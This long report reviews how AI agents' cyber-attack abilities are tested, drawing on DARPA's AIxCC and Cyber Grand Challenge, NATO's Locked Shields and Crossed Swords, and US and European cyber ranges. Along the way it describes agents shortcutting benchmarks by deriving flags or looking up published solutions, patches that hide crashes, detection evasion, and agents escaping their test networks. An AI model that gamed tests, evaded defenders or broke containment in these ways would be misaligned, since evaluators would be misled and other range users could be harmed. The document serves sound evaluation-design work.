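The table compares the final with the semifinal a year earlier. The final's figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal's counts come from DARPA (2024), and its total of 59 comes from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. All percentages are shares of the planted flaws.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
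|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected this to 63. Its presentation slides use the earlier count and so give lower rates of 77 and 61 per cent. The corrected announcement also describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of all 63 planted flaws; 43 of the 54 found is 80 per cent. Part of the improvement since the semifinal reflects changed conditions, because the semifinal ran in a much more restrictive environment and accepted a patch only from a system that had proved the flaw itself.

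The finalists also patched 11 of the 18 real flaws, all of them in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches, perhaps because the teams and software maintainers confirmed more after the announcement.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, which the slides define as one successful proof, patch, report judgement or link. Several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The seven systems spent $359,000 altogether, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, planted and real. The cost per flaw is the better figure for budgeting a search.

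Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits won $3 million with 219.4 points, and Theori won $1.5 million with 210.7. Theori lost 16 points for wrong submissions and would otherwise have come second.

Reliability mattered even more than accuracy. The final's challenges came in seven phases, and the Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped working after the third and fourth. Team Atlanta's system kept running and built most of its lead after that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Each system also had only one scored attempt, so a single crash could decide its place. The scores are therefore weak evidence about which language model was best at finding flaws. They also reflect older models. Theori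 mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

### What became of the systems

DARPA released four of the seven AIxCC systems as open-source software on the day of the results and promised the rest within weeks. By February 2026 all seven were public, but some of the contest's data was not. Zhang and colleagues warn that the systems are hard to reuse because their builders designed them for large cloud budgets, while many software maintainers have one machine. A follow-up project, OSS-CRS, is meant to make them easier to run and combine.

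DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and SQLite, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to take part. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators, although Trail of Bits has worked with the US health department on flaws in medical devices. The teams had to adapt their systems for this work, for example by producing reports people could read.

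### What AI testers can borrow

The Cyber Grand Challenge tested its competitors under nearly equal conditions, on identical, air-gapped hardware. AIxCC gave teams equal budgets but let them choose their own models and build their own infrastructure, so it compared whole systems rather than models.

Sealed environments are hard to prepare for. In 2016 the finalists could practise against the real contest server only in sessions that began without warning and averaged 30 minutes, which was too short to expose faults that appeared only after many rounds. DARPA wiped the server between sessions to protect each team's secrets. AIxCC held three unscored rounds before its final, and these revealed problems on both sides. An AI laboratory could likewise do one unscored run of its whole test before the real one.

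The most useful idea to copy is a proof of success that a computer can check. In the toy office, the range could write a new random string into the marked file before each run. An agent that returned the right string would almost certainly have read the file. Random strings would also have blocked the shortcut in ExploitGym, where agents could calculate the flags from published code.

Automatic scoring is less dependable for repairs. Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding agents patch the AIxCC flaws, then had human reviewers check every patch that passed the automatic tests. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Most intrusion tests measure only whether the agent got in, so they largely avoid this problem.

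Competitors will also exploit the scoring rules. In 2016, one team's attacks stole the four bytes and then trapped the rival's processor in an endless loop, which could slow its other services and lower their scores. Another team added a fake flaw that looked exploitable in common analysis tools but was unreachable on the contest hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. DARPA had kept its performance formula secret to prevent teams from exploiting it, but Price and colleagues concluded that the secrecy led some teams to misjudge what the formula measured. They recommend checking a scoring rule in advance against simple strategies, such as attacking without defending or doing nothing.

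The programs from the 2016 contest are now a public benchmark, *cb-multios*, which adapts them to run on ordinary operating systems. They are still useful for developing tools, but can no longer serve as a secret test. DARPA could write new flaws for each contest, but a laboratory that tests a new model every few months would need a steady supply of them.

Making a round repeatable also takes planning. Price and colleagues controlled every source of randomness they could, so that rerunning a round with the same inputs would give the same scores. Elapsed time caused the most trouble, because small delays in the network or operating system changed the result. AIxCC's records were weaker because teams chose which logs to send, and Zhang and colleagues usually could not establish why a system had succeeded or failed on a particular flaw. An AI agent's choices can vary between runs, so a recording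 of its actions is more useful than a guarantee that it would repeat them.

Outsiders made the most informative comparisons, using the published data. Both fuzyll and Zhang and colleagues estimated how a very simple competitor would have done, and both found that it could have challenged for third place. AI testers can make the same comparison by running a basic scripted attacker on the same range before reporting an agent's score.

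### Where the contests stopped

Neither contest tested what an intruder does after the first break-in. In the 2016 contest, an attacker scored as soon as it controlled a crash or read four bytes. It had no passwords to steal, no user accounts to take over and no second machine to reach through the first. AIxCC stopped even earlier, since an input that crashed a program counted as proof even if no one could use the crash to control a computer.

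The contests also did not measure how well a system evades defenders. AIxCC had no defender. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, rivals could study attacks in their network traffic and patch against them, and some teams sent useless attacks that might have hidden the real ones. But teams lost no points for a failed attack, and the defender could not expel an intruder. An agent in a defended office network has to decide whether a quick scan is worth the risk of an alarm.

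The toy office tests nearly the opposite skills. Its agent starts with an employee's password and may reach the file server by using stolen credentials and poor settings, without discovering a new flaw. A system that did well at one test might therefore do badly at the other. Recent government tests of frontier models cover more of these multi-step attacks. A range could test both sets of skills by adding an unpublished flaw to the office's mail server and giving some agents no password, then scoring the break-in separately from what follows.

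## How do NATO's live exercises work, and what part do AI agents play?

NATO's live exercises have thousands of human defenders who can notice an intruder and throw it out, which DARPA's contests lacked. CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated centre in Tallinn, runs two such exercises a year: Locked Shields, which trains defenders, and Crossed Swords, which trains attackers. Both have included AI, but public accounts contain very little about how well it performed.

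### Sixteen copies of one country

In Locked Shields, one red team runs the same attack against many blue teams, each defending its own copy of a fictional country's computer systems. If one blue team keeps its satellite link running and another loses it, the organisers can attribute the difference to the defenders, provided that the red team treated both alike.

The 2026 exercise had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations in 16 teams, who faced about 8,000 attacks over two days, according to CCDCOE. The first edition had four nations (SecurityWeek, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026). Countries now share teams. Ukraine, for example, joined Romania and Moldova (Rozouvan, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, 2026).

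If the red team spread its 8,000 attacks evenly, each blue team faced about 500, or one every two minutes over two eight-hour days. The count indicates workload better than difficulty, because the attacks ranged from defacing a website to long campaigns like those of state-backed groups.

The blue teams play a rapid reaction force that helps Berylia, a fictional ally. They defend power grids, 5G networks, satellite control, air defence and ordinary Windows and Linux machines, and in 2026 CCDCOE added an election system. Most players stay in their own countries and connect remotely.

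### Preparation and rehearsal

More than 100 companies help CCDCOE prepare the exercise. About a month before the main event, the organisers hold a full trial called the Partners' Run to check that the networks and the scenario work under pressure. In March 2026 it involved 16 blue teams from universities, companies and defence organisations, and about 6,000 attacks, according to Pihelgas, who took part. A trial on this scale can expose faults that don't appear on a quiet network, such as a server that fails in only one of the sixteen copies of the network. DARPA's unscored rounds before the AIxCC final served the same purpose.

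*Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), a master's thesis on Locked Shields 2024, compares interviews with blue team members to scores from the official exercise report. Successful teams used automation well and organised themselves flexibly, while poor preparation and slow communication hurt others. The thesis evaluates four teams in detail, which is too few to separate the effect of automation from that of experience or team size.

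### A power grid with real controllers

The most elaborate part of the 2026 exercise was the power system. The SANS Institute, a security training company, has provided a model power plant since 2025. The 2026 version had 69 physical industrial devices, including controllers and operator screens, and 99 virtual machines. SANS connected it to a transmission network that CCDCOE had already built.

Physical controllers have the quirks of an actual product, which Sandia's generic virtual controllers lack, but they take longer to reset. SANS staff restored every component to a verified state overnight, which is fast enough for a two-day exercise but far too slow for hundreds of runs of an AI agent.

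Most of the players are military staff with no background in electricity. Tim Conway of SANS says the main lesson is how to "operate critical infrastructure through a successful attack". An AI intrusion test could apply this lesson by measuring how long the power stays on after the agent gets in. SANS's technical lead also believes the players improve each year, but the company offers no scores to support this, and its account partly advertises its courses.

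### Scoring, and treating every team alike

Blue teams earn points for keeping services available, stopping attacks, reporting what happened, and handling legal and communications tasks. As in the Cyber Grand Challenge, the availability points discourage teams from protecting a service by shutting it down.

Different parts of the score need different evidence. Tammsoo explains that event logs help the organisers decide whether an automated attack succeeded against a particular service. A user simulation team acts as the public, and the official results include a separate score for that team's experience, so defenders can lose points for a website that responds but doesn't let anyone log in. Legal advice and press statements need human judges.

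The weight of each part of the score can decide who wins. Suppose the organisers award up to 40 points for availability, 40 for stopping attacks and 20 for everything else. These weights and the results below are invented.

| | Services available | Attacks stopped | Other tasks | Total at 40/40/20 | Total at 20/60/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A keeps everything running | 95% | 60% | 15 of 20 | 77 | 70 |
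| Team B shuts down weak servers | 70% | 90% | 12 of 20 | 76 | 80 |

The teams defended in opposite ways but score almost the same under the first weights, while Team B wins easily under the second. An AI tester who wants to know how hard a network was to break into should therefore use the attack results and ignore the total. Tammsoo cites broader complaints that exercise organisers care too much about points and too little about the behaviour behind them, and that reviews afterwards often rely on opinion instead of recorded evidence.

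Scores are comparable only if the red team attacks every team equally hard, which is difficult for human attackers. A person who repeats an attack on sixteen networks gets better at it, so the last team may face a more skilled opponent than the first. The attacker also gets tired, or gives up early on a team with a reputation for strong defence. Automation solves much of this, because a script can launch the same steps against every team at once. But a script can't adapt when a defender blocks it, so scripted attacks alone would be unrealistically easy to stop once a team had found the pattern.

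The shared power grid creates another problem, because a team can lose power through another team's mistake. According to SANS, when one team's generator failed in 2026, the shortage could spread to neighbouring teams' networks. This is realistic and teaches countries to cooperate, but SANS does not say whether the organisers adjusted the scores of teams affected by others' failures.

If an AI agent joined the red team, sixteen copies could start together with the same knowledge and no fatigue. But each copy might choose a different route, so one blue team could face a stolen password while another faced an attack on its web server. The organisers would have to define fairness as the same starting point, tools and time limit, instead of the same steps. They would also have to stop the copies from sharing findings, because a weakness found in one team's systems would help the agent attack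 the others.

Locked Shields compares defenders by keeping the attacker the same for all of them. A test that compares attacking AI agents has to keep the defence the same instead, which is hard with human blue teams because they learn from each attack.

### Crossed Swords trains the attackers

Crossed Swords mostly trains the attacking side, which makes it a closer precedent for AI intrusion testing. It began as a technical workshop and grew to include commanders, lawyers and operations that combine cyberattacks with physical force. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes it as a training opportunity for members of the Locked Shields red team, among others.

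Crossed Swords is much smaller than Locked Shields. The 2025 edition had about 240 participants from some 40 nations. Two cyber headquarters, one under Estonia's Cyber Command and the other under NATO's cyber centres, represented fictional countries, according to ERR News' *NATO's Crossed Swords cyber exercise gets underway in Tallinn* (2025). They planned and ordered both attacks and defences. Their forces included offensive cyber units, special forces and groups of "volunteers" representing the civilian hackers who join real wars.

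A yellow team watches the attackers and tells them what traces they leave. The software company Splunk supplied tools and staff for this team, and its *Crossed Swords 2025* describes how it collected data and advised the attackers on avoiding detection. An AI intrusion test could use the same arrangement to count the alerts an agent sets off as it moves through a network. If two agents both reached the file server, one after three alerts and the other after three hundred, a real company would have a much better chance of stopping the second.

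### AI as a tool for participants

The best-documented use of AI in these exercises is as an aid to human planners. In *Exercise Crossed Swords*, Dall and Hladky describe an experiment they ran as directors of the 2025 edition. They put freely available language models on their own small server so that the exercise material didn't have to go to an outside company. When a user asked a question, the software searched the scenario, NATO's planning doctrine and background books on the fictional countries for relevant passages, and gave these to the model with the question. Participants first planned without AI and then with it.

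Dall and Hladky report that the model produced results in seconds that would otherwise have taken several hours to compile. They add that users needed expertise to ask good questions and spot errors and gaps in the answers. These are impressions, without figures for the quality of the plans or the time people spent checking them. The order of the experiment also favoured AI, because participants already knew the problem when they started using the model. In a fairer comparison, half the groups would work with the model first and then without it, and the other half would do the reverse.

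This system answered questions about documents and did not attack anything. Some participants in 2025 used AI closer to the fighting. DVIDS's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (2025) quotes an American officer praising the exercise's "tactical AI‑assisted execution" and mentions "AI‑driven cyber tools" without identifying them. NATO as a whole was still cautious. tportal's *NATO simulirao kako bi izgledao digitalni kolaps Europe*, an article on a separate NATO exercise at Estonia's CR14 range, reports that NATO was developing a chatbot for commanders, based on an OpenAI model, but had not yet used it even in exercises.

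By April 2026, AI had become a main theme of Locked Shields. A CCDCOE representative told Rozouvan that language models were a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders, and that nothing comparable had existed a year earlier. The remark probably reflects what the organisers saw during the exercise, though it could also describe cyber conflict in general. CCDCOE could test the claim by recording which teams used language models and for which tasks, but the strongest teams might also be the most likely to adopt new tools, which would make it hard to tell how much the models helped.

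### AI as an opponent

An AI agent acting as the opponent chooses and carries out its own attacks, unlike a chatbot used by a human attacker. Locked Shields has automated red team attacks, as Tammsoo notes, but automation that follows a fixed script does not count as an AI agent.

CCDCOE says that its partners help to integrate AI "across key components of the exercise", which could cover almost anything. SANS gives one concrete example, in which AI generates election scenarios for the human players to deal with rather than acting as their opponent. Neither organisation describes an agent that planned its own intrusion into a blue team's network. Such an agent may have taken part without publicity, but there is no good public evidence of this.

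An agent might also attack the scoring server or the remote connections that players use to join from their own countries, so the organisers would need to test those boundaries at the Partners' Run first.

### AI as the thing being tested

A joint AI Research Team used the 2026 Partners' Run of Locked Shields to explore what defensive AI agents can do in realistic conditions. The team, which includes Pihelgas, has members from CCDCOE, the Netherlands Defence Academy and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. It has experimented with machine learning for years. It is interested in agents that sort large numbers of alerts, add background information, and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service.

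In one of the team's experiments, several machines had the same vulnerability, and the agent on each machine found it separately, at a different stage. Pihelgas concludes that the agents would have found it faster across the network if they had shared what they knew, but gives no detection rates and doesn't compare the agents with human defenders. It also isn't clear whether the AI team was one of the 16 blue teams or worked alongside them.

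In November 2026, Crossed Swords introduced AI agents into its offensive training, along with Daybreak, the OpenAI programme that gives approved security organisations access to its advanced models, according to Kovacs (2026) in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*. The active phase ran from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants, according to Teige (2026) in *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*, a personal newsletter.

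The fullest description comes from a statement OpenAI released on 17 November. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* (2026) reports from it that participants in a new training stream built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, using Daybreak in the exercise's technical environment. Sky TG24's *Cybersicurezza, accordo tra OpenAI e NATO* (2026) adds that the participants worked alongside the agents as operators, with particular attention to human oversight. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) also reports that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help.

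So agents were both a tool and an object of study in this exercise. "Evaluated" could mean anything from a participant watching an agent for an afternoon and deciding that it is too noisy to a laboratory counting successes over 200 runs. Neither Yeni Şafak nor Sky TG24 gives the agents' targets, the number of attempts, the success rate or the amount of human help. They also don't explain how the exercise network connected to OpenAI's models, which matters for containment if the agents were carrying out real attacks on the range.

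Much of this account comes from organisations with an interest in the outcome. OpenAI supplied the technology and wants governments to use it, and CCDCOE wants to show that its training is up to date. Their statements are reliable enough to establish that the training took place, but they are weaker evidence that the agents performed well.

OpenAI said in its statement that NATO used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both the models' input and output. The figure covers NATO's wider work with OpenAI, not just the exercise, and Sky TG24 points out that it doesn't directly measure effectiveness. An agent that fails repeatedly can use more tokens than one that succeeds on the first attempt.

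With modest extra effort, CCDCOE could use the same training to measure how well the agents perform. Each group would freeze its agent on the last day and hand it to the white team. The white team would run every agent on fresh copies of one small network, from the same foothold and without human help, while the yellow team counted the alerts. Readers would learn more from even a short table of successes, failures and alerts than from the current descriptions, though a week's exercise is limited evidence for any general claim about a model.

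### Exercise records as data

The recordings may be more useful to AI researchers than the final scores. Pihelgas argues that exercise data reflects attackers' and defenders' decisions, and the confusion around them, more realistically than many artificial datasets do. He suggests using the exercise data to train staff, study how the two sides interact and improve detection software.

Locked Shields recordings are unusual in two ways. Analysts can label malicious traffic by checking it against the red team's logs of what it attacked and when, whereas on a company's network they would often have to guess. The recordings also show how sixteen teams responded to broadly the same attack, so a researcher could compare what teams that removed the intruder did in the ten minutes after the first break-in with what the other teams did.

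Researchers could test a defensive AI agent by replaying two days of labelled network traffic and counting the attacks it noticed and the false alarms it raised. They would need to label the traffic carefully, because a failed attack and a harmless scan can look alike, and attackers under pressure may forget to log some of their actions.

The recordings could provide a human baseline for AI agents. If the red team usually triggered 40 alerts between first gaining access to a network and controlling it, testers could rebuild that network with the same sensors, run an agent on it and see whether the agent triggered fewer. The recordings alone can't show whether an agent can break in, because a recorded server can't respond to a command that nobody sent it during the exercise. An attacking agent therefore needs a live network. As with any reused network, testers would have to keep the recordings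 out of the model's training data.

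## Do US defence ranges have capacity to spare?

An AI laboratory that wanted time on a US defence range would have to compete with weapon programmes and military cyber teams. In 2015 those customers already wanted more than the ranges could supply. The ranges have grown since, but the Department of Defense is still short of the skilled people that each event needs.

### Demand outgrows four ranges

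The Defense Department's inspector general audited four cyber ranges that served the whole department (DoD OIG, 2015). The Joint Information Operations Range was a secure closed network, the Cyber Security Range copied the department's network, and a facility in Suffolk, Virginia, specialised in command and control. The fourth, the National Cyber Range (NCR), built whatever a customer asked for. NCR staff told the auditors that demand would exceed their capacity in fiscal 2015 and "significantly" exceed it in fiscal 2016, which ended in September 2016.

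Much of the new demand came from the Cyber Mission Force, the department's 133 teams of cyber operators. Each team had to complete a joint exercise to qualify and another every year after that. The Joint Staff expected this to require 133 exercises a year from fiscal 2017, a 71 per cent increase on 2013. That is one exercise per team. Several teams can share a large exercise, so the figure may overstate the range time they needed. Demand from weapon programmes also rose, because a 2014 rule made them start security testing earlier.

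Planning a major joint exercise took 8 to 12 months, and a complicated one could take 18. Tests took weeks to months. The auditors also found that the four ranges had no common way to save a network as a reusable template and needed a faster way to reset a network during an event. An AI evaluation would depend on both reusable templates and fast resets. The NCR's own tools already did some of this, so the finding may apply less to the NCR than to the four ranges as a group.

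The chairman of the group overseeing the ranges disagreed with the audit, saying that the ranges had met every request and that "no one has been turned away". There could still have been the shortage the auditors reported if customers waited, accepted a smaller event or never asked. He also complained that nobody had funded the extra requirements his group had identified. The department had budgeted an additional $172.3 million for the four ranges over fiscal 2014 to 2018.

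### The price of an event

The NCR ran 58 events in fiscal 2016, according to the National Cyber Range briefing of March 2017, although a chart on the same slide is labelled 55. That was about 40 per cent of all the events it had run in six years. Its budget that year was $19.7 million, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC)*, a budget document for fiscal 2018. For 58 events, that works out to about $340,000 each.

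This is only a rough average, which spreads the range's fixed costs over every event and leaves out what customers spent on their own staff, travel and equipment. A week-long test of one product presumably cost far less than a large exercise.

The same figures suggest that the average event occupied the equipment for roughly three weeks, including construction and cleaning, which is short compared with the months that people could spend planning. In 2016 the range had four test beds, each able to host a separate event, and it closed from mid-August for its security review and upgrade. The estimate assumes that every event used one test bed and that no bed stood idle while the range was open. Some events probably ran on other equipment, so the true average could be different.

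### Why buying machines is not enough

Range staff responded to demand by doubling the test beds, increasing computing power fivefold and tripling shared storage. Hardware is the easiest part of a range to buy. The 48 servers that could hold 192 copies of the toy office would cost $1.9 million at an assumed $40,000 each, less than the NCR's average spending on six events.

Secure rooms are much more expensive. Bloomberg Government's *GAO Urges More Progress in Pentagon Cyber Training* mentions a planned $100 million facility for handling highly classified information at the Army's cyber school in Georgia. That is the price of a whole building, not one test room, but it shows why a range that runs out of space can't just rent an office. Networks that operate at several classification levels also add cost and complexity to test events, according to the department's Director of Operational Test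 and Evaluation (DOT&E).

Skilled red-teamers have been scarce for at least a decade. In fiscal 2015 the test director's staff examined 33 weapon and equipment programmes and 13 exercises, and found red teams spread so thinly that they had no time to keep up with real attackers' techniques, Federal News Network reported. By fiscal 2018 the office was drawing on about 120 tests and assessments, and warned that demand for cyber expertise was "stressing available resources", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

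The shortage persisted in fiscal 2025. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports rising demand for adversarial cyber testing and calls for more testers, assessment teams and red teams. The office also planned to study how recent staff cuts had affected the department's expertise. It wants more people skilled in using AI for cyber attack and defence, which an AI laboratory would need from its hosts. These findings cover cyber testing across the department and don't show how many engineers the NCR has or how long its customers wait in 2026.

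### From one range to a complex

The department asked for $56.1 million in fiscal 2018 for a new project to expand its cyber testing capacity. It planned to keep the NCR's own running costs near $20 million a year until fiscal 2020 and then raise them to $35 million by fiscal 2022. The range has since become the National Cyber Range Complex, a group of facilities that the Test Resource Management Center operates over a shared secure network.

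Having several sites eases some of the shortages. Each can provide its own secure rooms and recruit local engineers, and customers at one site can use equipment at another. But the sites may still compete for the same few red teams. Without recent figures on completed events and refused or delayed requests, there is no way to tell whether the expansion has caught up with demand.

The complex would be most useful to AI testers for targets they can't easily build themselves. In 2017 the NCR was working with other defence offices on copies of control systems for buildings and aircraft data networks. An AI laboratory can build an office network on its own servers, but it would struggle to obtain military avionics.

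Getting access could also be difficult. The Test Resource Management Center says the complex serves the defence test, training, experimentation and acquisition communities, and Wikipedia's article adds other government bodies and industry. A private laboratory would probably still need a defence sponsor to explain why its test should come before a weapon programme's.

### The Persistent Cyber Training Environment

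The department's other response was to move much of its training onto the Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE), a platform that units can reach online. Congress directed the programme in the defence act for 2016. According to a U.S. Army budget document for fiscal 2018, the existing arrangements limited training capacity and lacked a common approach. PCTE was meant to fix both problems, and its first planned features included tools for scheduling events and allocating resources.

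DefenseScoop's *Cybercom's training platform adding more complexity for realistic scenarios* describes how units use Cyber Command's training platform. They connect remotely and work at one of three classification levels. They create networks by dragging parts into place with a tool called Rapid Range, instead of having engineers build them by hand. They can put real malware on the network and practise against an automated opponent when no red team is available. Teams can also rehearse a planned operation several times and change their approach after each attempt.

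The U.S. Army's *Integrating Cyber Protection Teams Into Training Exercises* describes an Army Reserve team using the Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE) as part of a larger exercise. After a fictional division asked for help with a cyberattack, the team connected its virtual tools to a copy of the division's network and looked for the most important systems. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM conducts annual Cyber Flag exercise* (2026) describes a much larger group, more than 600 people from over 20 nations, using PCTE for nearly three weeks in July 2026.

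The Army managed the purchase of the platform for Cyber Command. In June 2020, it was seeking a contractor for work worth up to $957.7 million (Rivers, 2020). Cole Engineering Services won the contract, according to MeriTalk. Part of the aim was to add new features faster (DefenseScoop, *New contract will enable faster capability insertion for military cyber training*).

PCTE has far more money than the NCR had, but its budget has not risen steadily. HigherGov's *Cyber Training Environment (CTE)*, a summary of budget documents, lists $115.0 million for fiscal 2024, $149.1 million for 2025 and a request for $125.0 million for 2026. These sums cover development as well as operation, so a cost per event calculated from them would not be comparable with the NCR's.

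Demand for the platform is high. At its annual user forum, a Cyber Command official said that other military commands were requesting access every day, according to DefenseScoop. However, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Roughly 500 Cyber Operators Draw Watchdog Scrutiny* (2025) reports that Congress's auditors found each service still developing its own cyber training, despite earlier instructions to create a joint model. Some spare range capacity may therefore be in separate service programmes, where an outside customer would have trouble finding it.

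*Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, a review by the test director's office (DOT&E) of the wider set of systems that includes PCTE, reports that PCTE had regular operational and security tests in fiscal 2025. But DOT&E considers the testing of the individual systems, including PCTE, too limited to judge whether they are effective and suitable for their users.

### Could either one take AI tests?

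An AI evaluation uses a range's resources in different proportions from a human exercise. Suppose a laboratory wants 200 runs of eight hours each on the toy office. With 20 copies running at once, the runs would take ten rounds, or 80 hours. Ten-minute resets between rounds would add less than two hours, for a total of about three and a half days. The 20 offices would contain only 260 virtual machines, a small load for a range built to host thousands. If staff need two months to plan the evaluation, planning will take far longer than the runs.

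The second evaluation should be much cheaper than the first if the range approves the office once rather than for every model. Evaluations could also run at night and on weekends, when fewer people are training.

Automation would reduce the need for red teams most, because the AI agent is the attacker. It would also save engineers from rebuilding networks by hand and checking every copy. It would do little to ease the shortage of secure rooms, and people would still have to approve the connection to the model, investigate strange results and respond when an agent attacks the wrong machine. Automation would save even less labour in tests against human defenders. If a blue team needs a full day for each run, 200 runs take 200 team-days, however quickly the network resets.

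PCTE seems better suited to repeated tests because its users already build their own networks and work against automated opponents. But many people share the platform, so an agent that broke out of its own network might disrupt another unit's training or find the tools that manage the platform. The NCR's partitions and cleaning procedures suit hostile code better, but its events need more preparation. A laboratory could develop and rehearse its test with a weaker model on a platform like PCTE, then move to the NCR to test a more capable one.

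### What the military plans to do with AI

Most published plans to use AI on PCTE are for running training. The 2026 budget request included automated help for users, faster network creation, more realistic user traffic and automated opponents. Army Contracting Command (2025) invited responses from companies on an AI help desk in August of that year. These tools could relieve overworked support staff, which would help AI testers indirectly.

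Cyber Flag 2026 came closer to a test of AI attackers. Its organisers expanded their use of AI to imitate the fictional enemy on PCTE, and the head of the opposing force said "we're using AI to better emulate them". He might have meant agents that chose and carried out their own attacks, or a chatbot that helped human attackers write their plans. Cyber Command gives no success rate or number of attempts, so the exercise is evidence that AI was used on the platform, but not of how well it performed.

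Cyber Command requested $138 million for AI in cyber operations for fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Networks & Digital Warfare* (2026). The command expects the figure to fall to $47 million by fiscal 2030. It wants AI that helps its operators sort data, spot malicious activity and respond faster. The ranges may receive little of this money.

The Army is already training AI agents before letting them work on its real network. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force set up in April 2026 has designed a defensive team made up entirely of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said the agents first operate "inside of a sandbox", where humans check their work and retrain them. Over time, they move onto the Army's network with tight limits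 on what they may do, and he said that none had yet strayed.

Eubank did not identify the sandbox in the remarks DefenseScoop quotes, so it could be part of PCTE or something the task force built itself. The decision to move an agent onto a live network is effectively a pass, and the Army could learn a good deal by recording how many attempts each agent needed to get one. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that human commanders decide which operational risks the agents may handle.

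## What national ranges exist outside the United States?

Many other governments own or fund cyber ranges. The most detailed published test of AI agents on one of them seems to come from Sweden, where researchers compared trained AI defenders with people. AI testers can learn different things from the ranges in Estonia, Finland, the Czech Republic, Japan, Singapore and China, partly because some are much easier for an outsider to use or copy.

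### Trained defenders on Sweden's range

The Swedish Defence Research Agency built and maintains Crate, a cyber range that has hosted technical tests and exercises since 2008. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) used it to create a network of 37 virtual machines for ordering spare parts, tracking maintenance and storing salary data. Lore, an automated attacker that combines machine-learning models with simpler rules, attacked the network for two hours while simulated staff carried on working. Lore needed about that long to reach its goals when nobody defended the network.

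The defender could only switch a machine off or block its traffic to the rest of the network. Both actions interrupt ordinary work, so the score combined the harm from the intrusion with the disruption from the defence.

The defending agents were trained by reinforcement learning and were not language models. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to reduce a numerical cost. Nyberg and colleagues trained the agents in a simulator, because training on virtual machines takes too long, and then tested them on Crate. Earlier agents of this kind needed retraining whenever someone added a computer to the network, but these could handle networks of different sizes because they worked from a database of machines and the relations between them.

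A hand-written defender that reacted to every alert was good at blocking Lore, but it also disrupted a lot of legitimate work. One of the learned agents consistently achieved a lower combined penalty for intrusion and disruption, and still kept Lore from finishing its attack. Five people with experience of reading security logs did better than any of the agents, mainly because they were better at recognising false alarms. A test with five people and one basic network is too small to establish how far the agents lag behind people, and Nyberg and colleagues say the approach needs much more work before it is practical.

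A laboratory could adapt the experiment to test an AI agent by running it in place of Lore and using Lore's two hours as the baseline. Crate can restore a saved network at any time, so every run could start from the same state. At two hours each, 200 runs on one copy of the network would take almost 17 days. The network model and recorded data are public, but Crate relies partly on proprietary scripts, so an outside laboratory could repeat the analysis more easily than the experiment.

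### Ranges that others can copy

The Czech KYPO platform avoids that problem because anyone can install it. Masaryk University has developed KYPO since 2013 and released it as open-source software in 2020 through CONCORDIA, a European Union research project. It runs on OpenStack, free software widely used to manage clouds, and e-INFRA CZ's *Cybersecurity platform* describes its use on the Czech academic cloud. The university has used it to teach students and train professionals. According to Masaryk University's *New release of KYPO CRP brings support for Windows machines*, the platform also builds on experience from national exercises held with the Czech cyber security agency. That release added Windows support, which matters for AI testing because the toy office, like most real offices, depends on a Windows domain controller.

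With an open platform, two laboratories can run the same test separately and find out whether the result depends on the range. They can also read the code to see what a reset restores. Although the software is free, *CTF as a Service* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for hacking contests, warns that platforms like KYPO need considerable hardware and specialist skills. Masaryk University's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform* states that active development has ended and points users to its successor, the CyberRangeCZ Platform, which is a better starting point for new projects. No study of an AI agent on KYPO seems to have appeared.

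*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an attacking language-model agent on two other platforms. On MHBench, an open-source range that also uses OpenStack, the agent had an hour per scenario and captured 67 of 164 flags across eight scenarios. The other tests used private scenarios from CYBER RANGES, a company in Cyprus that supplies armed forces and governments. In a military intelligence scenario, the agent took over all 16 machines when the network was undefended, but none when an AI defender was working on the same network.

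The second result is more striking and harder to check. Other researchers can download MHBench and repeat the first test, but the military scenarios are secret, so outsiders can't tell how difficult they were. All nine researchers work for CYBER RANGES or for Alias Robotics, whose own model was among those tested, so independent replication would be especially useful.

A drawback of openness is that agents can look up published solutions, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw in their experiments. A laboratory using KYPO or its successor should therefore keep its own test network private until it no longer needs the network.

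### An imitation internet and a fake company

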